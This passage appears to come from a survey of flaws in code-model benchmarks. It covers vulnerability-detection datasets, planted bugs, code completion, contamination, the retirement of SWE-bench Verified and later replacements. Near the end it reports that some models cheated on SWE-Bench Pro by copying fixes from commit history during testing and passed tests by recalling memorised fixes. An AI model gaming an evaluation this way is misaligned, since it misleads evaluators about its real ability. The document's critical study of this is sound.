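They could not identify any of the 151 that way. In 73 cases the answer depended on another function that the code calls, and in 64 it depended on the arguments that callers pass in. The other 14 depended on type declarations, global variables or the machine on which the program runs. Finding none in 151 random draws still allows, at the usual 95% confidence level, a true share of up to about 2%, so these datasets may contain self-contained vulnerabilities, but they are rare.

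Next, Risse and colleagues took 30 functions labelled "secure" from each dataset and tried to invent, for each function, a program in which it would be vulnerable. They succeeded for 82 of the 90. One of these functions copies fields from one record to another and crashes if the caller passes a null pointer in place of a record. I think a sceptic would call this half of the evidence weaker, because almost any C function that takes a pointer will crash on a bad one, and C programmers often leave such checks to the caller on purpose. But it supports the same point, since someone reading the function can't tell whether the caller checks the pointer.

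If the functions don't contain the answer, the high published scores need another explanation. Researchers usually report F1, which combines precision, the share of alarms that are right, with recall, the share of vulnerable functions that the system finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Risse and colleagues trained a simple classifier only on how often each word occurred in a function, without word order or program structure. Training and testing took 30 minutes on a laptop.

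| Dataset | Truly vulnerable, of 100 | Identifiable from the function alone | Best published F1 | F1 from word counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 39 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Devign | 47 | 0 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| DiverseVul | 65 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.11 |

On BigVul and Devign, a program can get most of the score from word counts alone, which aren't enough to determine what the code does. Risse and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove the published techniques rely on the same shortcuts. Word counts did badly on DiverseVul, so the better techniques there must be using something else, though it could be a subtler shortcut.

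They conclude that classifying single functions is not a sound way to evaluate vulnerability detectors, and that there is currently no evidence that these techniques can identify vulnerabilities in functions. In his keynote, Böhme goes further and says that a function contains no information that would explain its label. That seems too strong, because a function that copies data without checking its length deserves more suspicion than one that adds two numbers, whatever code calls it. An auditor with a week to read 10,000 functions could use a list that puts the most suspicious first.

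Ranking code for an auditor to read is a different task from giving it a yes-or-no label. The natural score for a ranking is the number of vulnerabilities that the auditor finds per day of reading, which F1 on the labels doesn't measure. A paper that claims its tool is useful to auditors would have to evaluate the ranking this way.

Risse and colleagues discuss several replacements. A detector could abstain when the function alone doesn't provide enough context, but on their evidence it would abstain almost every time. It could judge whole files or modules, which contain more context, but a developer would still have a lot of code to search for the vulnerability. It could also receive the whole repository along with the function. BigVul, Devign and DiverseVul record which version of the project each function came from, so researchers could rebuild that context. However, a model could still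 ignore the extra code and score well by using the old shortcuts.

Their most promising suggestion is to change the output. A detector could write a test that exploits the vulnerability in the real program. The developer can then run the test, and if the exploit works, the alarm is hard to dismiss as false. But writing a working exploit is much harder than only raising an alarm, and failing to produce one doesn't prove that the code is safe.

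### Rare cases and false alarms

Even a detector with all the context it needs can look far better on a benchmark than in use, because most real code is fine. Let p be the share of functions that are vulnerable, r the detector's recall and f its false-positive rate, the share of safe functions that it wrongly flags. Then

precision = r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p)).

For the detector in the earlier example, with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 10%, precision is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05), or 90%, when half the functions are vulnerable, and 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.099), or about 8%, when 1% are. The formula also covers the cases in between and beyond:

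| Share of functions that are vulnerable | Precision |
|---|---|
| 50% | 90% |
| 4.5%, as in BigVul | 30% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000 | 0.4% |

If only 1% of functions are vulnerable, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.9% for even half the alarms to be right. Devign can hide this problem almost completely because 47.9% of its functions are labeled "vulnerable".

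Researchers who can only get balanced data can still report recall and the false-positive rate separately, so that readers can substitute their own p. This works as long as the safe functions in the benchmark are about as easy to recognise as safe functions elsewhere.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning Based Identification of Inconsistent Method Names*, measured the effect on a related problem. A method name is inconsistent if it misdescribes what the method does. Several research groups had built systems to find such names, but every earlier evaluation had used equal numbers of good and bad names. They collected 2,443 bad names and 1,296,743 good ones from 430 projects, and tested five systems on a balanced sample and then on the whole collection. F1 for finding bad names was 61% to 70% on the balanced sample and 0.6% to 1.0% on the whole collection.

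Even the balanced scores were less impressive than they looked. A program that flags every name has a recall of 100% and a precision of 50% on balanced data, which gives an F1 of 67%. Two of the five systems scored below that. Based on the recall figures Wang and colleagues report, the systems flagged between 58% and 82% of the good names, which is more false alarms than developers would tolerate.

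Some of the suggestions from these systems, however, are good. Wang and colleagues mention that when the creators of one system sent 100 renaming proposals to active projects, developers accepted 73. But this trial doesn't show how many bad suggestions a developer would have to read if the tool ran on every method in a project.

### Bugs that researchers plant

Real bugs are scarce, so researchers who train bug detectors often make their own, for example by swapping one variable for another in a correct program. He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev (2022), in *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors*, separated the effect of using planted bugs from the effect of bugs being rare in real code. They trained a classifier on planted variable swaps, and it was nearly perfect on a test set made the same way. They then replaced the planted bugs in the test set with real ones from GitHub. Precision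 fell by 7% and recall by 56%. When they also added a large amount of correct code, precision dropped to 3%.

The two changes caused different problems. Real bugs were harder to find than planted ones, probably because a random swap often produces code no programmer would write. The correct code then triggered false alarms that outnumbered the remaining true ones.

He and colleagues did not give up on planted bugs. They trained a detector on them first and then on a smaller set with real bugs and a realistic amount of correct code. For variable swaps, the results on real bugs were:

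| Training data | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Planted bugs only | 3.4% | 35.4% |
| Real bugs only | 0% | 0% |
| Planted, then real | 64.8% | 13.7% |

The detector trained only on real bugs never raised an alarm, because it had too few examples to learn from. Planted bugs were therefore useful for training, even though testing on them gave misleading results. The final detector missed about six in seven bugs, but most of its alarms were right. He and colleagues preferred this balance because false alarms waste developers' time.

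They also ran it on the latest versions of 1,118 projects and inspected 100 of the 427 warnings about variables. Fifty were bugs, 10 concerned code quality, such as unused variables, and 40 were false alarms. Of 100 warnings about wrong operators, only 6 were bugs and 80 concerned code quality. This second detector might be useful to someone tidying up code, but it would not satisfy someone looking for the cause of a crash.

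Newer benchmarks such as SWE-bench use real bugs and feature requests, which removes the first problem for repair. The second remains because every SWE-bench problem requires a change, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a system raises false alarms about code that needs none.

### Completions that developers ask for

Code completion in an editor suggests the rest of a name or line as the developer types. Researchers have usually tested it by deleting a random piece of finished code and having a model restore it. In *When Code Completion Fails*, Hellendoorn, Proksch and colleagues (2019) compared these artificial completions with 15,245 completions that 66 developers had accepted in Visual Studio, Microsoft's editor. They created the artificial completions from the same files, so the two sets differed mainly in which words the model had to predict.

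They scored models by mean reciprocal rank. A correct suggestion counts as 1 at the top of the list, 1/2 in second place, 1/3 in third and so on, and the score is the average. Their best model, which kept learning from the developer's current files, scored 67% on artificial completions of names and 43.5% on real ones. A version that couldn't learn from those files scored 15.8% and 14.9%. Learning from local files helped on both tests, which fits Hardt's argument that rankings hold up better than scores, but its advantage fell from more than 50 points on the artificial test to about 29 on the real one.

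Developers mostly asked for help with method calls, and more than a quarter of all real completions were calls to methods in their own project. Research tools that recommend methods only from public libraries can't help with those calls.

Half of the completions took less than a second, presumably because the developer knew the name and wanted to avoid typing it. The slowest 10% took up more than half of the total time, and the best model scored 19% on completions that lasted over three seconds. A benchmark that counts every completion equally therefore mostly measures cases where the developer hardly needed help.

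The real data are also biased. They include only the completions that developers accepted, which were 24% of nearly 200,000 requests, and developers could accept the right answer only if Visual Studio offered it. Developers cancelled another 20% of requests, and some of those were probably the hardest cases.

Some researchers have since changed their methods to use data from developers' real work. *All You Need Is Logs* (2022) trains a completion system on anonymous records of how people use their editor. For *Language Models for Code Completion: A Practical Evaluation*, researchers released an editor extension, collected 2 million completions from over 1,200 users in a year, and examined 1,690 requests by hand to find out why models failed. *Why Personalizing Deep Learning-Based Code Completion Tools Matters* (2025) builds its tests from changes that developers really made, and cites Hellendoorn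 and colleagues as a reason for doing so.

The old method is still in use. *Evaluating Package-Level Scoping Strategies for Repository-Level Code Completion in Pharo* (2026) simulates completion requests by cutting names to their first two to eight characters, and describes this as standard practice. It also lists cases the simulation leaves out, such as developers who are exploring an unfamiliar library or have forgotten what a method is called. In Hellendoorn and colleagues' data, about 40% of completions began before the developer had typed any characters. If Pharo programmers behave similarly, a test that starts at two characters misses many requests, and these are probably difficult ones.

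### Names for methods that already have them

In method-name prediction, a system receives the body of a method and has to guess its name. The data are easy to collect, because researchers can take any method from GitHub and hide its name. But few programmers seem to need the answer, since someone who has finished writing a method has usually named it already. There are exceptions, such as a programmer who splits a long method in two and needs a name for the new part, but a random sample of GitHub methods isn't limited to such cases.

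Jiang, Liu and Jiang (2019), in *Machine Learning Based Automated Method Name Recommendation*, examined which methods code2vec, then the leading technique, named correctly. Of these, 48.3% were getters and setters, tiny methods that read or change one stored value, and 19.2% had names that could have been copied straight from the method's body. Jiang and colleagues then asked developers to rate how hard their own methods had been to name, and found that code2vec rarely worked on the methods that developers had needed help naming.

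Developers also rarely have to think about naming getters and setters because, as *Mercem* (2019) points out, ordinary programming editors can generate these methods, names included. *Mercem* therefore reports results for getters and setters separately from those for other methods, which any study of the task could easily do.

Researchers still publish on method name prediction in much the same form. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding before Naming! Enhancing LLM-based Method Name Prediction with Code Summarization*, test models on 200 Java and 200 Python functions from a standard dataset. They criticise the usual scoring, which counts the words that a predicted name shares with the original, and show that scores from some language models match human judgements more closely. This improves the metric. They justify the task by saying that good names are hard to find, particularly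 for novices, but they don't select methods that anyone found hard to name. Coordinated renaming, which Bellur and colleagues chose, also concerns names, but it starts when a developer is known to be changing some.

### Repair when someone has already found the bug

A repair system normally works in three steps. It finds suspicious lines, generates patches for them and runs the tests. Many systems find the lines with a formula called Ochiai, which gives each statement s a score:

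score(s) = failed(s) / √((failed(s) + passed(s)) × total failed),

where failed(s) and passed(s) are the numbers of failing and passing tests that run the statement. Suppose two tests fail and both run a certain line. If two passing tests also run it, its score is 2/√(4 × 2), or 0.71. If 14 passing tests run it, its score is 2/√(16 × 2), or 0.35, and the system tries it later.

In *You Cannot Fix What You Cannot Find!* (2018), Liu, Koyuncu and colleagues looked at how 14 repair systems handled this first step on Defects4J, which had 395 bugs at the time. The researchers behind HDRepair had assumed that the faulty method was known, which leaves far fewer lines to try. Other systems, including two from the same research group, used different versions of the same fault-finding software. Common fault-finding techniques could locate only some of the bugs. There were 246 bugs that no system had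 fixed, and Liu, Koyuncu and colleagues suspected that failure to find the fault was one reason.

Papers in this literature usually compared systems in a table of how many bugs each had fixed. If one system was given the faulty method and another had to search for it, the table compared results on two different tasks. A reader might attribute the first system's higher count to better patch generation when it was higher only because the system had been told where the bug was.

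Since then, SWE-bench has given systems the whole project and the text of an issue, so the systems have to find the fault themselves. Chandra, in Communications of the ACM, credits the benchmark with spurring the move to agents, which call a language model repeatedly and use tools to gather information between calls. Chandra also notes that some real issues contain a sketch of the solution. The task is still realistic for those issues, because the developer would have had the sketch too. The hypothetical repair group gives its system the faulty method, so it has gone back to the older, easier task.

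### When an idealised task is good enough

Researchers can reasonably reply that the tasks above are first steps, like the frictionless planes physicists start with, and that demanding full realism would stop ideas before they had a chance to develop. Bogomolov is sympathetic to this argument. He thinks a project can have a large impact long before it changes any product, and he lists the papers that introduced HumanEval and SWE-bench among the research behind today's coding tools. HumanEval's short puzzles were unlike most of programmers' daily work, but running the generated code against tests was a good idea that carried over to much larger tasks.

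The comparison with physics is helpful because it suggests a test. A physicist can add friction back as another term in the equation, and the earlier work remains part of the answer. Known fault locations can work the same way. The chance that a repair system fixes a bug is

P(finds the fault) × P(fixes the bug, given that it has found the fault).

If a patch generator fixes 30% of the bugs whose locations it receives, and a separate fault finder locates 60% of bugs, together they fix about 18%, provided that the bugs that are easy to find aren't also the easy ones to fix. Improving the patch generator's rate to 40% raises the total to 24%. Giving patch generators the bug locations does no harm in an evaluation as long as every competitor gets the same locations and the paper doesn't present 40% as the share of bugs that a developer could expect to see fixed.

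Researchers can use planted bugs for training, since He and colleagues could add real bugs as a second stage. But the evaluation needs to include real bugs, because nobody can work out recall on real bugs from recall on planted ones.

Single-function vulnerability detection fails in a different way. The right answer depends on the function's callers, so leaving them out removes the problem itself. A later step can't make up for the omission, because the label "vulnerable" doesn't specify what to look for in the callers. If the detector instead reported "crashes when `num_splits` is zero", a second program could search the callers for a missing check. The detector would see the same code, but its output would be useful in a larger system. Researchers in static analysis, which examines programs without running them, already distinguish between bugs that can be confirmed from the function alone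 and bugs that depend on a condition outside it.

It is sometimes hard to know in advance which kind of idealisation a task involves, so a first paper on a new task deserves some patience. A tenth paper deserves less, because by then somebody could have restored what the task left out and checked whether it mattered. Testing code completion on random deletions and method naming on bodies with hidden names had both drawn serious criticism by 2019. Researchers were still using both in 2026, usually because earlier papers had.

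### Work without an accepted benchmark

A field can also leave out most of what developers do, even if it chooses each task sensibly. Chandra names four kinds of work that have proposed benchmarks but no commonly adopted one: code transformation (such as moving a program to a new version of a library), code review, debugging, and reasoning about code. Code generation has more benchmarks than any of them.

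Chandra's explanation is that machine-learning researchers and software engineers want different things from a benchmark. The researchers like large benchmarks that a computer can score, so that they can measure small improvements while training a model. Engineers who build a product don't find those benchmarks realistic enough. They need examples close to their product, and will accept a small set that takes effort to run and perhaps a person to score. Such a set is too small and awkward for the researchers.

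Scoring is probably the main obstacle to using code review as a benchmark task. Tests can check a generated function, but a useful review comment might point out a confusing name, a missing case or a design that will cause trouble in a year, and two good reviewers often pick different things. Chandra suggests recording what a person would want to see in the answer to each example and scoring the model against that. This would be expensive, and he thinks a community could afford it more easily than a single company.

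Some of the gaps may be easier to fill. Bellur and colleagues took 1,573 recent renames for their new benchmark from projects' histories, where developers had recorded which names they changed together. The same histories contain library upgrades and other large transformations, and the developers' changes are a guide to what they wanted.

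## Building test data the model has not already seen

Project histories are a convenient source of realistic problems, but they are public, and language models train on public code. A model that has already seen a problem, or a similar one, may score well without being able to solve new ones.

Suppose that 40 of the invented repair group's 400 bugs were in the language model's training data. The system fixes 24 of those 40 and 68 of the other 360, which gives the 92 fixes in the results table. In general, if a system has seen a share d of the test problems,

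score = (1 − d) × (score on unseen problems) + d × (score on seen problems).

Here the reported score is 23.0%, but a company with new bugs should expect a score closer to 18.9% (68/360). Copied code, careless splitting and contamination all inflate scores in this way. Wrong labels cause a different problem, because a system can score higher by learning how the researchers labelled the data.

### Copied code

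Programmers often copy files from one project to another and change a few lines. If researchers randomly split a large collection of files into training and test sets, many test files will have a near-copy in the training set.

In *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code*, Allamanis (2019) looked for such files in ten datasets. The method compares the names and constants in two files by their Jaccard similarity, which is the number of distinct items they share divided by the number of distinct items in the two files combined. Two files with 50 different names each, 45 of them shared, have a similarity of 45/55, or 0.82. Allamanis treated files as duplicates if this similarity was above 0.8 and a second version, which also counts repeated names, was above 0.7. A manual check of 200 pairs found no false matches.

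The creators of these datasets had already tried to remove exact copies, but between 4.7% and 68.7% of the files were still duplicates. Allamanis then tested several systems on data with and without copies of training files:

| Task and system | Measure | With copies | Without copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing names, simple neural model | Accuracy | 17.7% | 8.6% |
| Completing names, PHOG | Accuracy | 61.4% | 48.9% |
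| Naming variables, JsNice | Accuracy | 55.0% | 34.4% |
| Naming methods, code2vec | F1 | 51.0% | 44.7% |

Duplicates doubled the simple model's score on names. Its accuracy on all code, including punctuation and keywords, rose only from 49.1% to 55.1%. Larger versions of the model gained more from the duplicates, presumably because they could memorise more of them. Duplicates can therefore also affect which model scores highest, which weakens Hardt's defence of benchmarks as a way of ranking methods.

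These systems are now old, but the check is still easy to run. Whether to remove the copies depends on the task. JsNice guesses readable names for scrambled JavaScript, and its creators told Allamanis that users often submitted code containing common libraries. For those users, recognising a library is part of the task, so a realistic test should include copies.

### Splitting by project and by date

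Files from one project share helper functions, naming habits and authors, so a random split gives a system clues it wouldn't have in a new project. Researchers can avoid this by putting each project entirely in either the training set or the test set. In one large Java dataset that Allamanis examined, this reduced the share of test files with copies in the training set from 24.1% to 8.9%.

Splitting by project can also make a test too hard. A completion tool inside an editor can read the rest of the developer's project, and Hellendoorn and colleagues' best model depended on doing so. A fairer test would let the tool learn from a project's earlier files, then evaluate it on later changes.

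Random splits can also put later code in the training set and earlier code in the test set, which Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) call "time travel" in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*. The invented repair group could make the same mistake without training a model. Its technique shows the language model three fixes for similar bugs. If the group searches the project's whole history for them, some may date from after the bug, and one may be a later copy of the correct fix. A developer facing the bug would not have had these later fixes, so the group should search only the history up to that day.

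### Wrong labels

To build a large vulnerability dataset, researchers usually collect code changes that fixed known vulnerabilities and label every function those changes touched as "vulnerable". But programmers often tidy up other functions in the same change, or adjust them to fit the fix.

Ding and colleagues drew 50 functions labelled "vulnerable" from each of several datasets, and three people judged whether each label was right. They found that only 24% of the labels from Devign were correct. For BigVul and DiverseVul they cite an earlier study, which found 25% and 60%. Risse and colleagues reported higher figures for all three datasets, with the largest difference for Devign, where they found 47%. That difference is too large to be explained by chance alone, and may reflect stricter rules, since Ding and colleagues rejected a function if the vulnerability was spread across several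 functions. Both groups report that most of the "vulnerable" labels in BigVul and Devign are wrong.

One might expect wrong labels to lower scores, and for a perfect detector they would. If only a share ℓ of the functions labelled "vulnerable" really are, a perfect detector flags only those, so its recall against the labels is ℓ. Its precision can't exceed 1, so

F1 ≤ 2ℓ / (1 + ℓ).

If label accuracy ℓ is 25%, a perfect detector scores at most 40% on BigVul. If ℓ is 39%, as Risse and colleagues estimated, it scores at most 56%. Ding and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter code model StarCoder2 scored 68.26%, and the best published score is 96%. If these estimates hold for the test data, both systems must have agreed with many wrong labels. They may have learned to recognise functions that security fixes tend to touch. Duplicated functions would also have helped, since 12.7% of the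 vulnerable functions in BigVul's test set appear in its training set.

Ding and colleagues built a cleaner dataset, PrimeVul, with 6,968 vulnerable functions and 228,800 safe ones. They labelled a function "vulnerable" if it was the only one that a security fix had changed, or if experts' notes in the public record of the vulnerability identified it. In samples, 86% of the labels from the first rule and 92% from the second were right. They also removed copies, including those that differed only in spacing. DiverseVul's filtering had removed only identical text, which left copies of 3.3% of its vulnerable test functions in the training data. Ding and colleagues also put older code in the training set and newer code in the test set.

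StarCoder2's F1 fell from 68.26% on BigVul to 3.09% on PrimeVul, and training it on PrimeVul raised the score only to 18.05%. These figures don't show how much of the fall came from labels, copies or dates. PrimeVul also has a smaller share of vulnerable functions (3.0% against 4.5%), which by itself lowers F1. The task remains doubtful even with PrimeVul's better labels, because they don't supply the missing callers that Risse and colleagues showed a detector usually needs.

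### What language models remember

Removing copies is harder when someone else trained the model. Companies rarely publish their training data, so researchers have to look for contamination in other ways.

Errors in a benchmark can reveal that a model has already seen it. One HumanEval problem includes an example that gives the median of −10, 4, 6, 1000, 10 and 20 as 15, when the correct answer is 8. When Koohestani and colleagues asked ChatGPT the question in December 2023, it also answered 15. A model that had not seen the problem might still get the median wrong, but it would be unlikely to give the same wrong answer.

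If the training data are available, researchers can search them for code similar to the test problems. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, cites a 2024 study in which Riddell, Ni and Cohan did this for HumanEval and MBPP. Models did 32% to 62.5% better on the problems most similar to their training data than on those least similar. Some of that gap may exist because common problems are also likely to be easy.

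Researchers can also test whether a model has already seen a problem by asking it to recite the answer. For each problem in SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns, trying different prompts to draw out details a model could produce only if it had seen the problem. Because GPT-5 had access to the real fix, a second model checked that its prompts didn't reveal too much. All three tested models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the changed code word for word.

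This is good evidence of exposure, but estimating d requires knowing how many problems each model could recite, which OpenAI didn't publish. A model can also benefit from having seen a fix that it can't recite, so failing to recite a fix doesn't show that the model never saw it.

### The rise and retirement of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI made SWE-bench Verified because it thought the original SWE-bench underestimated its models' abilities. OpenAI was using the benchmark to track how well its models could work on their own, as part of its policy on dangerous abilities, so an underestimate could hide a risk.

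OpenAI discarded a problem if any of its three reviewers found a serious fault. Reviewers flagged 38.3% of the problems for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject good solutions. Overall, 68.3% failed the screening. GPT-4o scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on the new one. The new set had a larger share of easy problems, but scores also rose among problems of similar difficulty, as one would expect if the screening had removed impossible ones. OpenAI warned at the time that models had probably trained on some of the problems, since they all came from public GitHub projects.

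Scores then climbed quickly. The SWE-bench website records a score of 65% in July 2025 for an agent with only 100 lines of Python. Progress then slowed, and the best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from limits in the models or flaws in the benchmark.

OpenAI chose 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. The most common fault was a test that required a detail the issue never mentioned, such as a particular function name, so correct solutions failed.

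These were the hardest problems for models, so the 59.4% rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. It corresponds to about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%. If those problems cannot be solved without inside knowledge, a perfect model that lacks it would score about 84%, only three points above the leader.

Some models had information that the problem descriptions left out. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter, which the issue didn't ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added such a parameter in about version 4.1. This doesn't prove that the model had memorised the fix, because a developer who knew later versions of Django might have guessed the same. But it shows how knowledge of a project's later history can help a model pass an unfair test.

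On February 23, 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and advised other companies to do the same. It argued that further gains increasingly measured exposure to the problems instead of ability. That argument is convincing for small differences near 80%, but less so for the earlier rise from GPT-4o's 33.2% to 74.9%. A model would have needed to memorise about 62% of the problems that GPT-4o failed to make that gain by memory alone, and OpenAI's published evidence doesn't show contamination on that scale.

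Epoch AI, a research group that tests models, labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified* but still runs 484 of the benchmark's problems.

### What replaced it

OpenAI at first recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks from a wider set of projects. OpenAI had tested it for contamination and found fewer and milder cases, and no model had reproduced a complete fix from memory. But the best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and in July 2026 OpenAI withdrew the recommendation.

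OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit behind that decision. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then investigated them under a researcher's supervision, and five engineers separately reviewed each one. The supervised agents judged 27.4% of the benchmark broken and the engineers 34.1%, so OpenAI estimated the share at about 30%. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes an independent audit of the whole benchmark, which found that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable.

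About 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken, yet the leading model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks had tests so lenient that incomplete fixes could pass, but by OpenAI's figures these account for only part of the score above roughly 70%. To pass the others, the model probably guessed or remembered the hidden requirements.

Models can also cheat in a simpler way, by copying fixes from a project's commit history during the test. They can do this even if they never trained on the problem. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models did this. Benchmark designers can prevent it by deleting later commits and blocking internet access.

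Ganhotra complains that OpenAI published its conclusions about both benchmarks without saying which tasks had failed, so other researchers can't simply remove them. Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to come with an audit trail that covers manual reviews, hidden requirements in the tests and checks for leakage, plus a second score on any cleaner subset. OpenAI and Anthropic already know about memorisation, and both included footnotes about it next to the SWE-Bench Pro scores in their announcements of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

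No single benchmark has become the standard. Some newer ones ask engineers to write new tasks instead of taking them from public repository histories. One of these, *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026), has 100 change requests for 87 open-source projects. Pigott published 24 of the requests and kept the other 76 secret. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Pigott chose the tasks because they were difficult for current models, so these scores can't be used to estimate success on ordinary work.

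Some benchmarks use code that was never public. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes ten tasks from private codebases that the company licensed from other businesses. The best system, Claude Fable 5.1, solved 38.8%, and GPT-6 Astra came second. On ExpertCrowd-SWE, GPT-6 Astra beat Fable 5.1 by about 17 points. This reversal may have nothing to do with contamination, since Real-SWE has only ten tasks and the two benchmarks ran the models with different software. But because the rankings differ, buyers can't yet treat either one as settled.

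### How common these faults are

HumanEval and SWE-bench attract more scrutiny than most benchmarks, so their faults might be better known but not unusual. Two large reviews suggest that many other benchmarks have similar problems.

*Code Benchmarks Should Prioritize Rigor, Reliability, and Reproducibility* (Cao, Chan and colleagues, 2025) examined 672 code benchmarks from 2014 to 2025. Of these, 79.8% reported no steps to address contamination, 67.1% reported no removal of duplicates and 46% reported no quality check. Two people labelled each paper independently and agreed well. They counted a step as missing if the paper didn't mention it, so some researchers may have done more than they reported.

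The number of new benchmarks with manual checks rose from 84 in 2024 to 193 in 2025, and the share of benchmarks that follow good practice is rising. But researchers are producing so many benchmarks that the number of flawed ones is growing too.

Cao and colleagues turned their findings into HOW2BENCH, a 55-item checklist that runs from choosing the task to releasing the data. All 49 researchers they surveyed thought a checklist would help. About 16% hadn't known that they should clean noisy data, and a checklist can help with that. Others knew what to do but lacked the time, which a checklist does little to fix.

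Koohestani and colleagues judged that 218 of the 273 benchmarks they assessed had poor maintenance or data quality. They also tried to repair one, HumanEval, using their method BenchFrame, in which one person corrects a benchmark and another reviews every change. They fixed wrong solutions and unclear descriptions, almost doubled the number of checks in the tests and added edge cases such as empty inputs. The corrections took more than 100 hours and the review another 16, or about 42 minutes per problem in total.

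They then ran ten open models on the original and on the new version, HumanEvalNext. Scores fell by an average of 31.2 percentage points. The order changed as well:

| Model | HumanEval | HumanEvalNext |
|---|---|---|
| Nxcode-CQ | 87.2% | 51.2% |
| CodeQwen1.5 | 87.2% | 11.0% |
| deepseek-coder | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| Magicoder | 76.8% | 53.7% |

Koohestani and colleagues suspect that some of the formerly top-ranked models had benefited from leaked problems. That is plausible, but the researchers had also made the problems harder, and CodeQwen1.5 fell so steeply that there may be another cause, such as the format of its answers. To isolate the effect of contamination, they would have needed new problems as difficult as the old ones. They acknowledge that HumanEvalNext will leak too.

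### Choosing a new test set

Researchers who need fresh problems have several options, and they can combine them:

| Choice | Cost in comparability | Cost in effort |
|---|---|---|
| Split by date | Newer models need newer problems, so old scores don't carry over | Low if the data have dates |
| Split by project | The test may be harder than work in a familiar project | Low, but it needs many projects |
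| Keep problems private | Outsiders can't check the problems or run their own tests | High, because someone must write or license them and run every test |
| Renew problems continually | Batches differ in difficulty, so baselines must run again | Never ends |
| Mutate old problems | Changes may make problems easier or harder | Low for automatic changes, high if people check them |

Splitting data by date prevents contamination only if the test problems are newer than the language model's training data, not just newer than the researchers' own training set. Researchers still need to search for older copies of these problems, because somebody may have fixed the same bug in another project years ago.

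LiveCodeBench continually collects new problems from programming-contest websites and groups them by date, as JetBrains Research explains. Researchers can then compare a model's scores on problems from before and after its training ended. A sudden drop at that point suggests contamination, particularly if models with later training dates don't show it. A steady decline for every model more likely means the problems are getting harder.

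Renewing a benchmark of contest problems is manageable because new problems come with tests. Renewing a benchmark of real bugs takes more work because someone has to get each old version of a project running and check that its tests are fair. JetBrains Research wants companies to sponsor this maintenance and conferences to reward it, since papers about maintaining existing benchmarks are hard to publish.

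Private problems stay out of training data for longer, but readers have to trust whoever holds them. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on an internal benchmark, up from 68.5% for the previous model, but Ganhotra points out that the announcement didn't explain what the benchmark contained or how anyone had checked it. Pigott's arrangement is a reasonable compromise, since outsiders can inspect the 24 public tasks while the other 76 stay hidden. Even hidden tasks are exposed a little each time someone sends them to a company's model, so the holder also needs assurance that the company won't train on them.

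Mutating a problem is the easiest way to detect whether a model has memorised the answer. A researcher might change "add one to every number" to "subtract three from every second number", then correct the tests to match. If a model solves the original but fails a mutated version that should be no harder, it was probably relying on memory. Renaming variables is a weaker test, because the model may still recognise the problem. Real bugs are difficult to mutate, since a small change can break other parts of the project.

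Benchmark creators can also slow leakage by putting the data behind a password or including a "canary", a unique string that marks the file so that companies can leave it out of their training data. Both depend on the cooperation of everyone who copies the file, and neither helps if the original fix is already on GitHub.

The invented repair group could keep its 400 old bugs, so that readers can compare its result with earlier papers, and add bugs that developers fixed after the language model's training ended. It should run both repair methods on both sets. Both methods use the same model, so contamination may raise their scores about equally and leave the gain unchanged. But it may raise the new technique's score more, because three fixes from the same project could lead the model to reproduce a fourth that it saw in training. If so, the gain should shrink on the new bugs.

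At Koohestani and colleagues' rate of 42 minutes per problem, checking another 400 bugs would take 280 hours, and real bugs probably take longer to check than HumanEval's puzzles. The group might check only 50. Each bug would then be worth two percentage points, more than the 1.5-point gain the group is trying to confirm. A clean set of that size can expose severe contamination, but it is too small to confirm the gain.

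## Scoring code by more than its tests

The invented repair group counts a bug as fixed when all the project's tests pass. A developer who reads the patch may disagree because the patch handles only the case in the test or is written in a way the project would never accept. Researchers can score a system's output by comparing it with a reference text, running tests, asking a person or a language model to judge it, or asking whether a project's maintainers (the developers who decide which changes go in) would merge it.

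### Similarity to a reference text

Exact match, the strictest comparison, counts an output as correct only if it is identical to the reference. This is reasonable when only one answer is correct, as when a developer is completing the name of an existing method. For anything longer, it rejects outputs over harmless differences, such as `return x + x` when the reference is `return x * 2`.

BLEU gives partial credit. It uses p₁, the share of the output's words that also occur in the reference, and p₂, p₃ and p₄, the same shares for runs of two, three and four words:

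BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4),

where B is a penalty for outputs shorter than the reference and is otherwise 1. Suppose a developer has described a function as "returns the number of active users", and two systems each write a summary of it:

| Summary | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "returns the number of inactive users" | 5/6 | 3/5 | 2/4 | 1/3 | 0.54 |
| "counts users who are currently active" | 2/6 | 0/5 | 0/4 | 0/3 | 0 |

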